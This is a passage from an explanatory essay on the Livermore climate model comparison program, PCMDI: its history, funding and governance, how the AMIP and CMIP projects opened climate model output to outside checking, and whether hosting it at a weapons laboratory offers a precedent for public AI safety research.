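# The Livermore climate model comparison program: open science inside a weapons laboratory, and what it suggests for public AI safety research

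## What the program is, and who owns, funds and directs it

The Program for Climate Model Diagnosis and Intercomparison (PCMDI) is a research group at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. It compares the computer models that scientists around the world use to study the climate. Since 1989 it has helped to organise these comparisons, written software and standards for the data, and made the results available to other researchers. Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, draw heavily on these results.

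Livermore's main job is to design nuclear weapons, but PCMDI's work there is unclassified and public. That makes the program a possible precedent for housing public AI safety research at a weapons laboratory, meaning research on how AI systems fail and how to prevent it, with methods and results that anyone can check. The precedent is easy to misread because Livermore controls little of what PCMDI is known for. The Department of Energy's science office pays for the program, an international body directs the main comparison project, and the groups that build the models decide whether to join.

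### Why models of the same planet disagreed

A climate model is a computer program that uses physical equations and approximations to simulate the atmosphere, and usually the ocean, ice and land as well. A typical model calculates temperature, pressure, wind and dozens of other quantities at each point on a grid around the globe, then repeats the calculation for a slightly later time.

Climate models of the 1980s and early 1990s used coarse grids. *AMIP* (Gates, 1992) reported that in the first large comparison, the models with a regular grid had points about 2.5 to 4 degrees of latitude apart, or roughly 280 to 440 kilometres. A thundercloud is far smaller than that, so modellers had to supply a simplified rule for how much cloud forms under given conditions. Each group simplifies in its own way, according to the World Climate Research Programme's *CMIP Overview*, so two competent groups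 can start from the same physics and get different climates.

Even when simulating only the present climate, models varied surprisingly widely in cloud cover, rainfall and air temperature, as Potter, Bader and colleagues recalled in *Celebrating Two Decades of the Program for Climate Model Diagnosis and Intercomparison* (2011). Some of the disagreement came from individual components. An international project that began in 1982 compared only the code that calculates how radiation passes through the air. Even for cloudless skies, the codes differed by some 30 to 70 watts per square metre in their heat radiation, according to Durack, Taylor and colleagues in *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP)*, a preprint of January 2025. By comparison, doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere changes the planet's energy balance by roughly 4 watts per square metre.

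Robert Cess, an atmospheric scientist at Stony Brook University, led the first organised attempt to find out why whole climate models disagreed about warming. The project, FANGIO, began in 1984. Because computer time was scarce, Cess had each group raise and lower the sea surface temperature in its model by 2°C, rather than simulate a century of rising carbon dioxide, and calculate how much the flow of energy in and out of the planet changed. The more extra heat a model sheds to space when its surface warms, the less it has to warm to get back into balance. Differences in how clouds responded explained most of the spread among the nineteen model versions that took part. Cess and his colleagues pointed out in 1990 that nobody could have learned this from a single model.

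Most comparisons before then had been much looser. At a symposium for PCMDI's twentieth anniversary, the Canadian modeller George Boer remembered colleagues as fiercely protective of their results, and Lennart Bengtsson, a former director of the European weather forecasting centre, described groups exchanging maps and diagrams. If two groups had run different experiments, a reader could not easily tell whether a difference between their maps came from the models or the experiments.

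### Larry Gates's proposal

W. Lawrence (Larry) Gates had worked on climate at the University of California, Los Angeles, the RAND Corporation and Oregon State University. He was a driving force behind a 1975 National Academy of Sciences report that called for a national climate research program with international coordination. In the late 1980s he proposed that the Department of Energy's Office of Energy Research, now the Office of Science, fund a standing program to compare climate models systematically and document how they differed. Department official Michael Riches started the funding in 1989 with a colleague.

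The program fit the Department of Energy's existing work. The department was responsible for research on fossil fuels, and in the early 1980s, before the IPCC existed, it had drawn up a plan for research on carbon dioxide and climate. It had also backed Cess's comparison. The U.S. Department of Energy's *PCMDI Fact Sheet* credits the department with founding the program, while an October 1996 article by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory credits the laboratory. The department's account seems closer, since it funded Gates's idea.

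Potter and colleagues give two reasons for basing the program at Livermore, and Durack and colleagues repeat them. The first was access to computers. Climate models needed the biggest machines available, and the Department of Energy's computing centre for unclassified research was on the Livermore site from 1974 to 1996. PCMDI could offer foreign groups free computer time and a visit to Livermore to use it. Twelve modelling groups ran their simulations for the first comparison there, and for many participants it was the first chance to run their model for longer than one simulated year.

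The second reason was that Livermore already had an atmospheric science group with a broad range of skills. Michael MacCracken had led its climate modelling since 1968, as he relates in *Retired, but still active, in climate and global change science*. The modelling covered subjects ranging from volcanic eruptions and carbon dioxide to the climatic effects of nuclear war.

This history comes mostly from insiders. Durack and Taylor work at PCMDI, Potter used to, Bader once ran it, and Riches is a co-author of the anniversary account. In the public review of *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP)*, the climate scientist Bjorn Stevens called the preprint "needlessly self congratulatory" and warned against giving the impression that model comparison began with PCMDI's first project. Gates himself traced model comparison back to the 1950s. Insiders' accounts are usually reliable on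 dates and on who asked whom for money, but less reliable on how much the program mattered.

### Livermore's earlier climate work

Livermore's skill in climate modelling grew out of its weapons work. The laboratory said in 1996 that its climate modellers were using computing skills first developed to simulate nuclear explosions, and that its atmospheric science came from efforts to predict where fallout would go.

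Livermore's connection to climate modeling goes back to Cecil "Chuck" Leith, a mathematician who had worked on the Manhattan Project and then simulated nuclear explosions at the laboratory. Hamilton (2020), in *At the dawn of global climate modeling*, reconstructed this history from interviews and scattered reports. In the late 1950s Leith wanted a new use for his knowledge of fluid flow, partly because he thought a test ban might shrink weapons research. Edward Teller, the physicist who directed the laboratory, encouraged him to model the atmosphere. Leith wrote the code in Stockholm in the summer of 1960 and was running a model on Livermore's new computer by the end of the year. Hamilton considers it reasonable to call this the first comprehensive model of the global atmosphere. It included evaporation and rainfall, and it simulated the cycle of day and night years before rival models did.

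Teller's motives are less clear. *The Livermore Atmospheric Model (LAM)*, a short online history, attributes his approval to a long-standing interest in modifying the weather. Hamilton notes that Leith never explained the approval, and that Teller had already given a talk on warming from carbon dioxide in 1957.

Leith dropped the model around 1965 and published almost nothing about it. He impressed other scientists with animated films of the results, but they could not examine the numbers. MacCracken, who had been his graduate student, suggested to Hamilton that this was because the laboratory had no culture of valuing journal articles and because good graphics were hard to produce. Classification does not seem to have been the obstacle, since Leith took his films to meetings around the country. Livermore had one of the best climate models in the world but gave other researchers very little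 to check, which counts against the idea that it was naturally open about climate science.

Some of the work survived in a simplified version that MacCracken built, which averaged conditions around each circle of latitude. It was used into the mid-1980s by Livermore scientists, including Gerald Potter, who later worked at PCMDI.

### Who does what

Livermore belongs to the Department of Energy. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for nuclear weapons, oversees the laboratory, and a contractor runs it. The University of California held the contract when Gates described the first comparison in 1992. PCMDI's staff at Livermore are therefore employees of a weapons laboratory and subject to its rules, including those on visitors and computers.

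PCMDI's money comes from another part of the same department. In April 2022 PCMDI named as its main funder a regional and global modelling program several levels down in Biological and Environmental Research (BER), a program of the Office of Science. An older PCMDI description lists two funding programs with different names, also within BER. Gates's 1992 paper acknowledges the department's Environmental Sciences Division, which was also on the research side. The program has therefore depended on the civilian science budget from the beginning, and its funding is tied more closely to climate research than to weapons.

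Scientific direction comes from outside the department, from the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP), an international body that coordinates climate research. One of its working groups organised the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP), the first large comparison that PCMDI ran. WCRP also governs AMIP's successor, the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which compares models that join the atmosphere to the ocean. The CMIP Panel now oversees the project's science, and an infrastructure panel oversees its data and the systems that carry them.

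PCMDI reported in its 2022 description that it led the infrastructure panel, so it is more than a contractor to these committees. The Department of Energy does not direct CMIP, but people it pays have considerable influence over how CMIP works.

The modelling groups also have a say in the program, arguably the most important one, because without their simulations there is nothing to compare. Before each phase, the organisers ask the groups whether they want another one. For the sixth phase, CMIP6, a group had to run a small core set of standard experiments and could then choose any, all or none of the specialised projects. The organisers approved a specialised project only if at least eight groups committed to its experiments. This arrangement was partly a response to complaints. Durack and colleagues acknowledge that groups had felt obliged to run everything in the previous phase, and an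 anonymous referee of their paper wrote that the pressure can leave teams too little time to improve their models. Participation is voluntary, though staying out of the world's main comparison presumably does some harm to a group's reputation.

### The IPCC is a separate body

CMIP and the IPCC are separate, though scientists and officials often use the names interchangeably. CMIP produces simulations, researchers analyse them and publish papers, and the IPCC assesses the published papers. The IPCC neither commissions nor owns CMIP.

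PCMDI itself has added to the confusion. In its older description, written before the IPCC's fourth report came out in 2007, PCMDI said it supported modelling studies "initiated by" the IPCC. In the 2022 version, it attributed them to WCRP instead. The numbering is also confusing, because the organisers skipped a formal CMIP4, partly so that CMIP5 would match the IPCC's fifth report.

The planning of CMIP6 is better evidence of how CMIP and the IPCC relate. Scientists met to design CMIP6 in 2013, before anyone knew whether there would be a sixth IPCC report. They chose a schedule that would suit one, to spare modelling groups a last-minute rush. The IPCC is the most prominent user of CMIP's results and its calendar affects CMIP's schedule, but CMIP could continue without it.

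Gates was also an author of chapters in early IPCC reports, and PCMDI says it has contributed to every report since the first in 1990.

### From AMIP to CMIP7

The table uses figures from Durack and colleagues, who caution that data volumes for the early phases are rough. A terabyte is a thousand gigabytes, and a petabyte is a thousand terabytes.

| Phase | Planning began | Experiments | Data | What PCMDI did |
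|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMIP1 | 1989 | 1 | about 1 gigabyte | Coordinated the project, provided computer time, stored the output |
| AMIP2 | 1993 | 1 | about 500 gigabytes | Stored and distributed the output |
| CMIP1 | 1995 | 1 | about 1 gigabyte | Hosted the output |
| CMIP2 | 1997 | 2 | about 500 gigabytes | Hosted the output |
| CMIP3 | 2003 | 12 | 39 terabytes | Collected and distributed the output; wrote software to put it in a common format |
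| CMIP5 | 2008 | 37 | 1.5 petabytes | Sought partners for a shared international archive; revised the software |
| CMIP6 | 2013 | 322 | over 16 petabytes | Led the infrastructure panel; maintained standards and input data |

AMIP tested the atmosphere alone. Every group fed its model the observed sea temperatures and sea ice of 1979 to 1988, so the ocean could not be a source of disagreement. This also meant that AMIP could not project future climate, and WCRP set up a steering group for models with a working ocean in November 1990. That group and its small CMIP Panel planned the first CMIP phase, and PCMDI agreed to host the data. (WCRP's overview credits a different body, the Working Group on Coupled Modelling, with founding CMIP in 1995. Durack and colleagues date that group to 1997.)

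Sources also disagree about when AMIP results first reached the IPCC. Durack and colleagues write that the 1990 report assessed early AMIP results. This is hard to believe, because Gates's own paper describes the 1990 comparison as an earlier exercise that used long-term average sea temperatures, and in 1992 he still expected the AMIP simulations to take until 1993. The results more likely first appeared in the IPCC's second report, in the mid-1990s.

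PCMDI's job grew with CMIP3. In 2003 David Bader, then its new director, agreed to collect and distribute the simulations that scientists would use for the IPCC's fourth report. More than 1,200 scientists received data, and they wrote over 300 journal articles. By the time planning for CMIP5 began, PCMDI had realized it could not manage alone and asked an international group of data centres for help. This led to the Earth System Grid Federation (ESGF), a network of servers in several countries that stores and distributes the data. PCMDI is now one of several institutions that keep the archive, with special responsibility for the standards that let the parts of the federation work together.

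PCMDI still helps design the seventh phase, CMIP7. Its researchers Paul Durack and Karl Taylor co-wrote the CMIP7 plan, *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track* (Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues, October 2025). WCRP expected the first CMIP7 data in mid-2026.

### Livermore also builds a model

PCMDI evaluates climate models from all over the world. It is a different group from the team that makes the Energy Exascale Earth System Model (E3SM), the Department of Energy's own climate model. Several institutions build E3SM, but its leadership is also at Livermore.

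PCMDI is separate from the laboratory's model builders, but not by much. E3SM's principal investigator, David Bader, used to run PCMDI, according to the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory staff profile *David C. Bader*. The two groups already overlapped in 1996, when the model builders, who worked in the laboratory's Atmospheric Sciences Division, ran twenty simulations for AMIP, the comparison that PCMDI was coordinating.

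The laboratory that employs the program's staff also has a model in the comparison, and an outsider might reasonably worry about favouritism. This arrangement is common in climate science. GFDL, a US government laboratory with one of the oldest climate modelling groups, takes part in CMIP7 while one of its scientists, John Dunne, co-leads the CMIP Panel. The field is small, and most of the people who know how to compare models have spent time building them. Protection against favouritism has to come mainly from common experiments and published output, which let rival groups check the comparison.

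## Four views of what the Livermore case shows

Nobody seems to have published an argument from PCMDI to AI safety research. The closest work is about AI models of the climate. Ullrich, Barnes and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations for Comprehensive and Independent Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Earth System Models*, call for independent tests of climate models built with machine learning, and several of them work at Livermore. Whether an AI model gets the climate right is a different question from whether an AI system is dangerous, though. Applying the Livermore case to AI safety is therefore an inference, and people could reasonably come to at least four conclusions:

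- A weapons laboratory can be a good host for public research.
- The openness came from outside the laboratory, so hosting works only where the same outside conditions exist.
- The case is a warning, because one government could withdraw something the world relied on.
- The case has little bearing on AI, which has far more military value than climate data.

These views are compatible up to a point. Someone could think Livermore was a good host and still think one government had too much power over the program.

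### A weapons laboratory can be a good host

Large technical projects need powerful computers, people who know how to use them, and an employer that will still exist in thirty years. A weapons laboratory already has all three because the government wants them for weapons work, and a civilian program housed there can share them.

The best historical support comes from *Entangled histories* (2012) by Paul Edwards, a historian of computing and climate science. Edwards points out that the earliest global climate models relied on numerical methods very similar to those weapons designers used to calculate shock waves. Scientists learned how carbon moves through the air, the oceans and living things partly by tracing radioactive carbon. The networks that tracked radiation from the Fukushima nuclear accident grew out of systems built to follow fallout from weapons tests. Edwards concludes that without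 the weapons designers and testers, scientists would know much less about the atmosphere.

In a later talk, Edwards (2016), in *Knowledge Infrastructures for a Changing Planet*, described frequent exchanges between classified and civilian science, which shared people as well as equipment. He thought the connection became even more significant after the Cold War, when the weapons laboratories turned some of their expertise and machines to other uses. PCMDI was one of his examples. (He called it responsible for CMIP, which gives it too much credit.)

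The laboratories benefited too. According to *Nuclear weapons' surprising contribution to climate science* (2012), a press release from the publisher of Edwards's article, they would have had a weaker case for funding without a new direction. That may help explain why Livermore kept PCMDI, but it can't explain why the program started there, because it began before the laboratories had lost their Cold War mission.

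Edwards's history shows that weapons science helped climate science, but it doesn't show that a weapons laboratory was a better home for PCMDI than a university or civilian laboratory would have been, and he doesn't claim that it was. The case for Livermore based on its computers also weakened in 1996, when the unclassified computing centre left and PCMDI stayed. After that, the laboratory offered mostly staff and continuity. Nearly two dozen of its scientists were working on PCMDI research, according to a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory page archived in 2013.

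### Doubts about the laboratories as hosts

In the mid-1990s the purpose of the weapons laboratories was uncertain, and some politicians wanted Livermore to become a civilian laboratory. The Los Angeles Times' *Weapons Labs Are Struggling to Find Their Role in the '90s* (1994) described shrinking budgets. It also reported that when a visitor entered Livermore's weapons offices, secretaries put out knee-high signs to warn the staff not to discuss classified matters.

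Greg Mello, a disarmament campaigner, thought this would fail unless the weapons work left first. In *Livermore National Laboratory* (1996), he cited a culture of secrecy, managers who cared mainly about weapons, and competition for money between weapons programs and anything new. Livermore was also expensive, at about $250,000 a year for each scientist, engineer or manager, including support staff and other costs. He suspected the government would usually do better to spend its research money elsewhere. He wanted Los Alamos, the other laboratory that designs nuclear explosives, to take over Livermore's weapons work, and Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory to run the civilian programs.

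In *An Alternative To The Galvin Report*, the economist William Weida (1995), with Ann Markusen of Rutgers University, applied a similar argument to all three weapons laboratories. They doubted that a successful conversion to civilian research could coexist with a weapons program of any significant size. They argued that secrecy cuts scientists off from their peers and makes their research worse. It can also cut them off from their own colleagues. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson (2005) notes that some achievements of weapons designers are only partly known even inside the laboratories.

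Physics Today's *Encouraging research at the nuclear labs* (2010) recalls that when Cheryl Rofer signed on in 1965, she accepted that researchers on other subjects could be called to weapons work if the country needed them. Ideas flowed between the two kinds of work, which supports Edwards's view. But some AI safety researchers would presumably refuse a job that could require them to work on weapons.

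Some politicians concerned with security rather than disarmament also wanted to separate the two kinds of work. The Heritage Foundation's *Improving Security at the Department of Energy's Weapons Labs* describes bills by two Republican members of Congress that would have moved the weapons laboratories into the Department of Defense and many of the Department of Energy's other programs into civilian agencies.

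Mello and Weida were writing about converting whole laboratories, and Mello allowed that civilian missions might succeed on a small scale. Their argument is therefore compatible with PCMDI, which had been doing unclassified international work at Livermore for years when they wrote. PCMDI had two dozen scientists at a laboratory with about 7,200 full-time staff in 1996. A national AI safety program could be much larger, and would then compete with weapons programs for money and managers' attention in a way that PCMDI probably never did.

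Weida and Markusen also suggest why PCMDI might have avoided the usual problems. Weida argues that the more useful a laboratory's work is to outsiders, the more easily its staff can work with them. Modelling groups wanted what PCMDI had, whereas universities and companies have little use for weapons research.

The strongest evidence against the good-host view comes from climate science. Nuclear winter is the hypothesis that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and chill the planet after a nuclear war. Andrew Ross, a doctoral candidate in history, writes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025) that scientists have divided on it largely by employer since the 1980s. Those at universities and civilian agencies generally expect severe effects, while those at Livermore and Los Alamos have criticised their findings. Ross writes that the weapons laboratory scientists do not collaborate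 with the civilian researchers, who learn about the laboratories' work from conferences and publications.

Ross plainly sides with the civilians, and his recent examples come from Los Alamos. The laboratories also have some reason to stress uncertainty, since a National Academies committee concluded in June 2025 that too much was unknown to say how severe the effects would be. But the possibility of nuclear winter is awkward for a weapons laboratory, because a successful first strike makes much less sense if it would ruin the attacker's own harvests. Edwards counts nuclear winter among the subjects on which climate science and weapons research met, and it seems to be the one on which they cooperated least. AI safety findings could be similarly awkward for a weapons laboratory if they cast doubt on systems that its sponsors want to use.

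### The openness came from outside the laboratory

In the early 1960s, other scientists could check almost none of Leith's climate model. Three decades later, the same laboratory was coordinating a comparison that outsiders could analyse for themselves, so much of the difference must be due to something other than the laboratory.

PCMDI's archive was probably open because of the people PCMDI answered to: its civilian funder, the international bodies and the modelling groups. The modelling groups may have mattered most. A foreign research centre has little reason to hand over its simulations if it can't see anyone else's, so a closed archive would have attracted few of them. Durack and colleagues count participants' agreement to let other researchers scrutinise their output as one of the two main achievements of model comparison.

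On this view, a government that put AI safety research in a weapons laboratory but left out the independent funder, outside direction and voluntary partners would be copying the wrong part of the Livermore arrangement.

The comparison with Leith is only suggestive, because much else changed between 1960 and 1990, including how scientists everywhere shared data. PCMDI's own contribution is also hard to dismiss. The Department of Energy had backed Cess's comparison before PCMDI existed, and PCMDI's staff later built many of the tools that made sharing practical. By 1997 the archives held tens of thousands of files from dozens of model configurations, and outside pressure alone would not have fixed the inconsistent formats and names that made them hard to use.

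Insiders differ on how much credit the program deserves. PCMDI claims in a fact sheet that the program, working with international partners, "inspired a fundamental cultural shift" towards open model output. Durack and colleagues write, more modestly, that by the time of CMIP3, in the early 2000s, the culture of climate research had evolved to make open data sharing an expected practice. Their account is easier to believe. Outsiders probably created the demand for openness, and people at Livermore did much of the work of meeting it.

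### One government could withdraw it

PCMDI's funder is outside the laboratory but is part of the US government. The institutions and people behind CMIP and similar projects depend on continued national support, as Edwards noted in 2016, and in 2026 that support was in doubt.

The Department of Energy helps set CMIP's data standards and has provided one of only a few global hubs for the data. In *Trump cuts threaten US role in global climate modeling*, Chelsea Harvey (2026) reported that, as of March 2026, it was unclear whether the department would do either for CMIP7, or whether it would contribute simulations. A Livermore spokesperson could not answer her questions before publication. Paul Durack, the lead author of the history quoted above, had left Livermore for a state agency in Western Australia. He told Harvey that US leadership in CMIP had been "quite diminished" for at least a year.

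The department's own model, E3SM, was in similar trouble. Undark (2025) reported in August that proposed federal budgets would end E3SM's use for climate-related activities, one of its core functions.

The threat came from a change of political priorities, so PCMDI would have been just as exposed even if it had done everything right. A public AI safety program funded by a single government would face the same risk, and perhaps a greater one, because its findings might annoy the companies and officials who want to deploy AI quickly.

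But "the world had come to rely on it" could refer to CMIP or to its Livermore hub. Scientists relied on CMIP, which Harvey reports will continue with or without the United States. Without the hub, data would be harder to get and the US would lose its influence over the standards, but the comparisons would continue because other countries run models and keep copies of the data. The worst case that John Dunne, co-chair of the CMIP Panel, described to Harvey, in which CMIP7 fails to improve on CMIP6, would be a serious loss but far from a collapse.

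Civilian laboratories face this problem too. The White House announced in December 2025 that it intended to dismantle the National Center for Atmospheric Research, a civilian institution in Colorado, which put the center in greater danger than Livermore's climate program. More than 2,000 employees left the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration during 2025, including modelling experts who would have helped with CMIP7. It is therefore not clear that moving PCMDI to a civilian laboratory would have protected it. The risk comes from depending on a single national funder, whichever institution hosts the program.

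### Climate output is not like AI capability

A hostile government gains little from another country's simulation of rainfall in 2080. Parts of AI safety research are much more sensitive, because testing whether a system is dangerous can mean finding out what harm it can do. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists tests of whether a model could substantially accelerate biological research on the scale of a state program. Publishing every detail of such a test could help people who want to cause harm.

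Rules for outside testers reflect this. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises one set of commitments under which AI developers generally have to bring in independent evaluators, who must follow strict security and confidentiality protocols. The evaluators get access to a model's internal calculations and to the versions with the fewest safeguards. Climate scientists don't need such an arrangement to use CMIP data.

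AI is also closer to Livermore's main business than climate modelling is. AIwire's *LLNL Launches AI Innovation Incubator (AI3)* (2021) described the laboratory's plans to use AI for national security decisions and for designing new molecules, including energetic materials, which include explosives. It also mentioned climate models. A safety researcher at Livermore might therefore have colleagues who want the capability that the researcher considers dangerous.

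Companies own many of the most capable AI models and have commercial reasons to keep the details private. Weida and Markusen raised a similar concern about the laboratories in 1995, warning that corporate secrecy should not replace military secrecy there.

Still, the contrast between harmless climate data and dangerous AI is too simple. Climate results can bear directly on nuclear strategy, as nuclear winter shows, and much AI safety research carries little risk, such as measuring how often a publicly available model gives false answers. PCMDI already publishes evaluations of some AI systems. Its *AIMIP (Prototype)* presents results from a project, led mainly by the Allen Institute for AI, that compares AI weather and climate models from groups including NVIDIA and Google Research. This is decent evidence that people at a weapons laboratory can openly assess AI built by companies, but weak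 evidence about the harder case of models that might help someone make a weapon.

### Questions that divide the views

Most of the disagreement comes down to five questions:

- **What produced the openness?** If the modelling groups and the international bodies did, an AI program would need partners with similar power to walk away. If Livermore's staff did, the choice of people matters more than the choice of institution.
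- **Did security rules limit it?** Mello and Weida expected secrecy to obstruct civilian research. Evidence that PCMDI's foreign collaborators struggled to visit or use its computers would support them, even though the data was public.
- **Did the findings stay credible?** Livermore climate scientists came under public attack for their conclusions. It matters whether critics held the weapons laboratory against them, and whether the laboratory defended them.
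- **Who could end it?** Congress, the White House, the Department of Energy and the laboratory each had some power over the program. An AI program's designers would want to know which of them used it, and what survived.
- **What carries over to AI?** Common tests and published results might transfer easily to low-risk research on public models, and hardly at all to research on the most dangerous capabilities.

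## How the comparisons made climate models open to outside checking

To check a climate model, an outsider needs to know what experiment it ran and have access to its output. In the 1980s Cess gave modelling groups a common experiment but collected only a few numbers from each. AMIP and CMIP asked for far more output and, over about twenty years, opened it to anyone with an internet connection.

### Nineteen models and one simple experiment

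To save computer time, Cess had the groups change the sea surface temperature in their models instead of the carbon dioxide level. Each group did one run with the sea 2°C colder than normal and one with it 2°C warmer, both with the season fixed at July. The group then reported how much infrared radiation the planet sent to space and how much sunlight it absorbed in each run.

Cubasch and Cess, in *Processes and Modelling*, a chapter of the IPCC's 1990 report, give the formula that turns these measurements into a warming:

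ΔT = λ × G, where λ = 1 / (ΔF/ΔT − ΔS/ΔT)

G is the heating that a change such as extra carbon dioxide causes before the climate responds, about 4 watts per square metre (W/m²) for a doubling of carbon dioxide. ΔT is the change in surface temperature, ΔF the extra infrared radiation that escapes to space, and ΔS the extra sunlight that the planet absorbs. The planet warms until ΔF minus ΔS equals G and its energy is back in balance. λ is therefore the number of degrees of warming for each W/m² of heating.

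Suppose a model's warm run is 4°C warmer than its cold run, emits 9.2 W/m² more infrared and absorbs 0.8 W/m² more sunlight. For each degree, that is 2.3 W/m² more infrared and 0.2 W/m² more sunlight, so λ is 1/(2.3 − 0.2), or 0.48. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 4 W/m² of heating, which would warm this model by 0.48 × 4, or 1.9°C. Cubasch and Cess give these per-degree values for a planet on which only temperature and water vapour respond. If only temperature responded, the planet would emit 3.3 W/m² more for each degree and would warm by only 1.2°C. Water vapour increases the warming because warmer air holds more of it, and it is a greenhouse gas that also absorbs some sunlight.

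Clouds make the sum much less certain. At present they trap about 31 W/m² of infrared radiation and reflect about 44 W/m² of sunlight, so on balance they cool the planet by about 13 W/m². The table uses invented models to add a cloud response to the example above.

| What clouds do between the cold and warm runs | Extra infrared emitted (W/m²) | Extra sunlight absorbed (W/m²) | λ | Warming from doubled carbon dioxide |
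|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.2 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 1.9°C |
| Reflect 4 W/m² less sunlight | 9.2 | 4.8 | 0.91 | 3.6°C |
| Reflect 4 W/m² more sunlight | 9.2 | −3.2 | 0.32 | 1.3°C |

A change of 4 W/m² is less than a tenth of the sunlight that clouds reflect today, yet the most sensitive of these models warms almost three times as much as the least sensitive. *Intercomparison and interpretation of climate feedback processes in 19 atmospheric general circulation models* (Cess, Potter and colleagues, 1990) reported a similar spread in real models, with sensitivity varying roughly threefold.

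Cess and colleagues could trace most of that variation to clouds because a model can calculate its radiation twice, once with its simulated clouds and once as if the sky were clear. The models responded similarly in the clear-sky calculation.

Even the direction of the cloud effect was unclear. If warming reduces cloud cover, more infrared escapes, which cools the planet, but more sunlight also gets in. If clouds rise to colder levels, they emit less infrared to space and add to the warming. Clouds that hold more water are brighter and reflect more sunlight, but they may also trap more heat. Cubasch and Cess saw no way to work out the net result in advance.

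The same chapter lists a case from the UK Meteorological Office. One version of its model warmed by 5.2°C when carbon dioxide doubled. A version with a new scheme that tracked the water in clouds warmed by 2.7°C. When the modellers also let the clouds' effect on radiation vary, the warming fell to 1.9°C.

Cess's experiment was a rough guide to real warming, since the planet has seasons and its oceans warm unevenly. Finding the cause of the models' disagreement also didn't remove it. At PCMDI's anniversary symposium in 2009, Cess said the range of sensitivities showed no sign of narrowing, according to Potter and colleagues.

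The comparison showed that competing groups would run an experiment someone else had designed. Institutes in Beijing and Leningrad took part, as did Livermore, according to the affiliations listed for Cess and colleagues. But the groups shared little more than averages for the whole globe and for circles of latitude. Those averages were enough to answer Cess's question about clouds, but they left someone who wanted to check the Indian monsoon with almost no usable data.

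### AMIP gave outsiders a decade of output

AMIP replaced the artificial warming with the observed sea temperatures and ice of 1979 to 1988, so scientists could compare the results with what really happened in those years. The organisers also recommended one value for the strength of sunlight (1,365 W/m²) and one for carbon dioxide (345 parts per million). Durack and colleagues report that the comparison included 27 versions of atmospheric models.

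Each group had to submit the same list of results. Every extra item used up scarce storage, so the WCRP working group, PCMDI, the modellers and other interested scientists negotiated at length before settling on 32 variables, such as temperature and wind. Cess had asked for averages, but AMIP required a value for each of the decade's 120 months, at points around the globe and at several heights. Somebody interested in the monsoon could now look at every model's results for India in July 1983.

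The groups sent their results to Livermore on hard drives or over the internet, in whatever format they used. PCMDI converted the results to a single format and put them on a file server. Outside teams then registered for 26 "diagnostic subprojects", each of which examined one aspect of the simulated climate across the models.

Before AMIP, the people who analysed a model were usually its builders or their close collaborators. In AMIP, a specialist with no stake in any of the models could examine all of them. PCMDI also published descriptions of how each model worked. Phillips, who wrote them, asked readers to report any errors or inconsistencies and gave his telephone number and email address.

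Demand was strong enough for a second round, AMIP2, which covered 1979 to 2001. A panel reviewed 38 proposals for subprojects. The list of variables grew to 114 and included results for every six hours, which scientists need to study individual weather systems. Potter and Cess used the new archive to study clouds again, comparing 19 of the models with satellite measurements of the radiation entering and leaving the planet.

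More output also meant more work for the groups. AMIP2's organisers asked for statistics on how energy moves through the atmosphere. Modellers complained that these statistics were laborious to compute and that hardly anyone used them, so the organisers dropped them from later lists.

A good result in AMIP was only weak evidence about future warming, because the observed sea temperatures kept every simulated atmosphere from straying far.

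### CMIP added oceans, history and the future

In the first phase of CMIP, groups submitted only control runs, in which sunlight and carbon dioxide stay constant, so that others could see whether a model that simulated the ocean as well as the atmosphere produced a steady and realistic climate.

The models did not all use the same conditions. PCMDI's *CMIP*, a short history of the early phases, reports that groups used values for sunlight from 1,354 to 1,370 W/m² and for carbon dioxide from 290 to 345 parts per million. After allowing for the planet's shape and the sunlight it reflects, that range in sunlight amounts to a difference of nearly 3 W/m² in heating, not far short of the effect of doubling carbon dioxide. Some of the differences between the control runs may therefore have come from the inputs.

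CMIP2 added a deliberately unrealistic experiment in which carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year, doubling in about 70 years. PCMDI notes that this made the heating grow nearly twice as fast as it had in recent decades, and that the experiment left out the cooling effect of industrial haze. The results were therefore no use for checking the models against the temperature record, but the rapid heating produced a clear response in every model, which made the models easy to compare with one another.

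CMIP3 made it possible for outsiders to compare simulations of the climate from about 1860 to 1999 with observations. The modelling groups then continued the simulations into the twenty-first century under several emissions scenarios. The organisers encouraged them to run the same experiment several times, because a simulated climate varies by chance, as the real one does. In a single simulation, several warm years that occur by chance can look like a response to carbon dioxide.

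The models themselves also showed signs of progress. Many earlier ones had needed artificial corrections to the exchanges between the atmosphere and the ocean, but by CMIP3 most did not.

CMIP5 introduced forecasts for the next decade or so, which started from the observed state of the climate. Groups also made such forecasts from past start dates, going back to at least 1970, so outsiders could compare them with what actually happened.

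Yet groups could still choose many of their own inputs. Durack and colleagues note that in the CMIP5 historical runs, two leading American models used different data on past sunlight, volcanic eruptions and land use. If the two models simulated the twentieth century differently, an analyst would have had to work out whether the models or the inputs were responsible. The organisers did not set up a project to collect a standard set of inputs and distribute it to everyone until 2016, for CMIP6.

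The core experiments that CMIP6 required of every group were:

- `amip`: the atmosphere alone, with observed sea temperatures and ice, as in the original AMIP.
- `piControl`: a steady climate at pre-industrial levels of carbon dioxide.
- `1pctCO2`: carbon dioxide rising by 1% a year, as in CMIP2.
- `abrupt-4xCO2`: carbon dioxide suddenly quadrupled.
- `historical`: the climate from 1850 to 2014.

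Modelling groups tend to run these experiments anyway while they develop a model, so the core added fairly little to their work. The core also lets researchers compare new models with old ones. The optional projects covered subjects such as ice sheets, volcanic eruptions and proposals to cool the planet deliberately. In all, 49 modelling groups took part in CMIP6.

The organisers also relaxed their limits on what scientists could request, and the list of variables reached 2,062. More than a quarter of these came from two groups or fewer, including 185 that no group supplied. Durack and colleagues admit that such results are of limited value in a comparison, and that nobody could review the whole list carefully. Even so, the number of variables supplied by at least three groups more than doubled, from about 670 in CMIP5 to 1,500.

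### Names, formats and software

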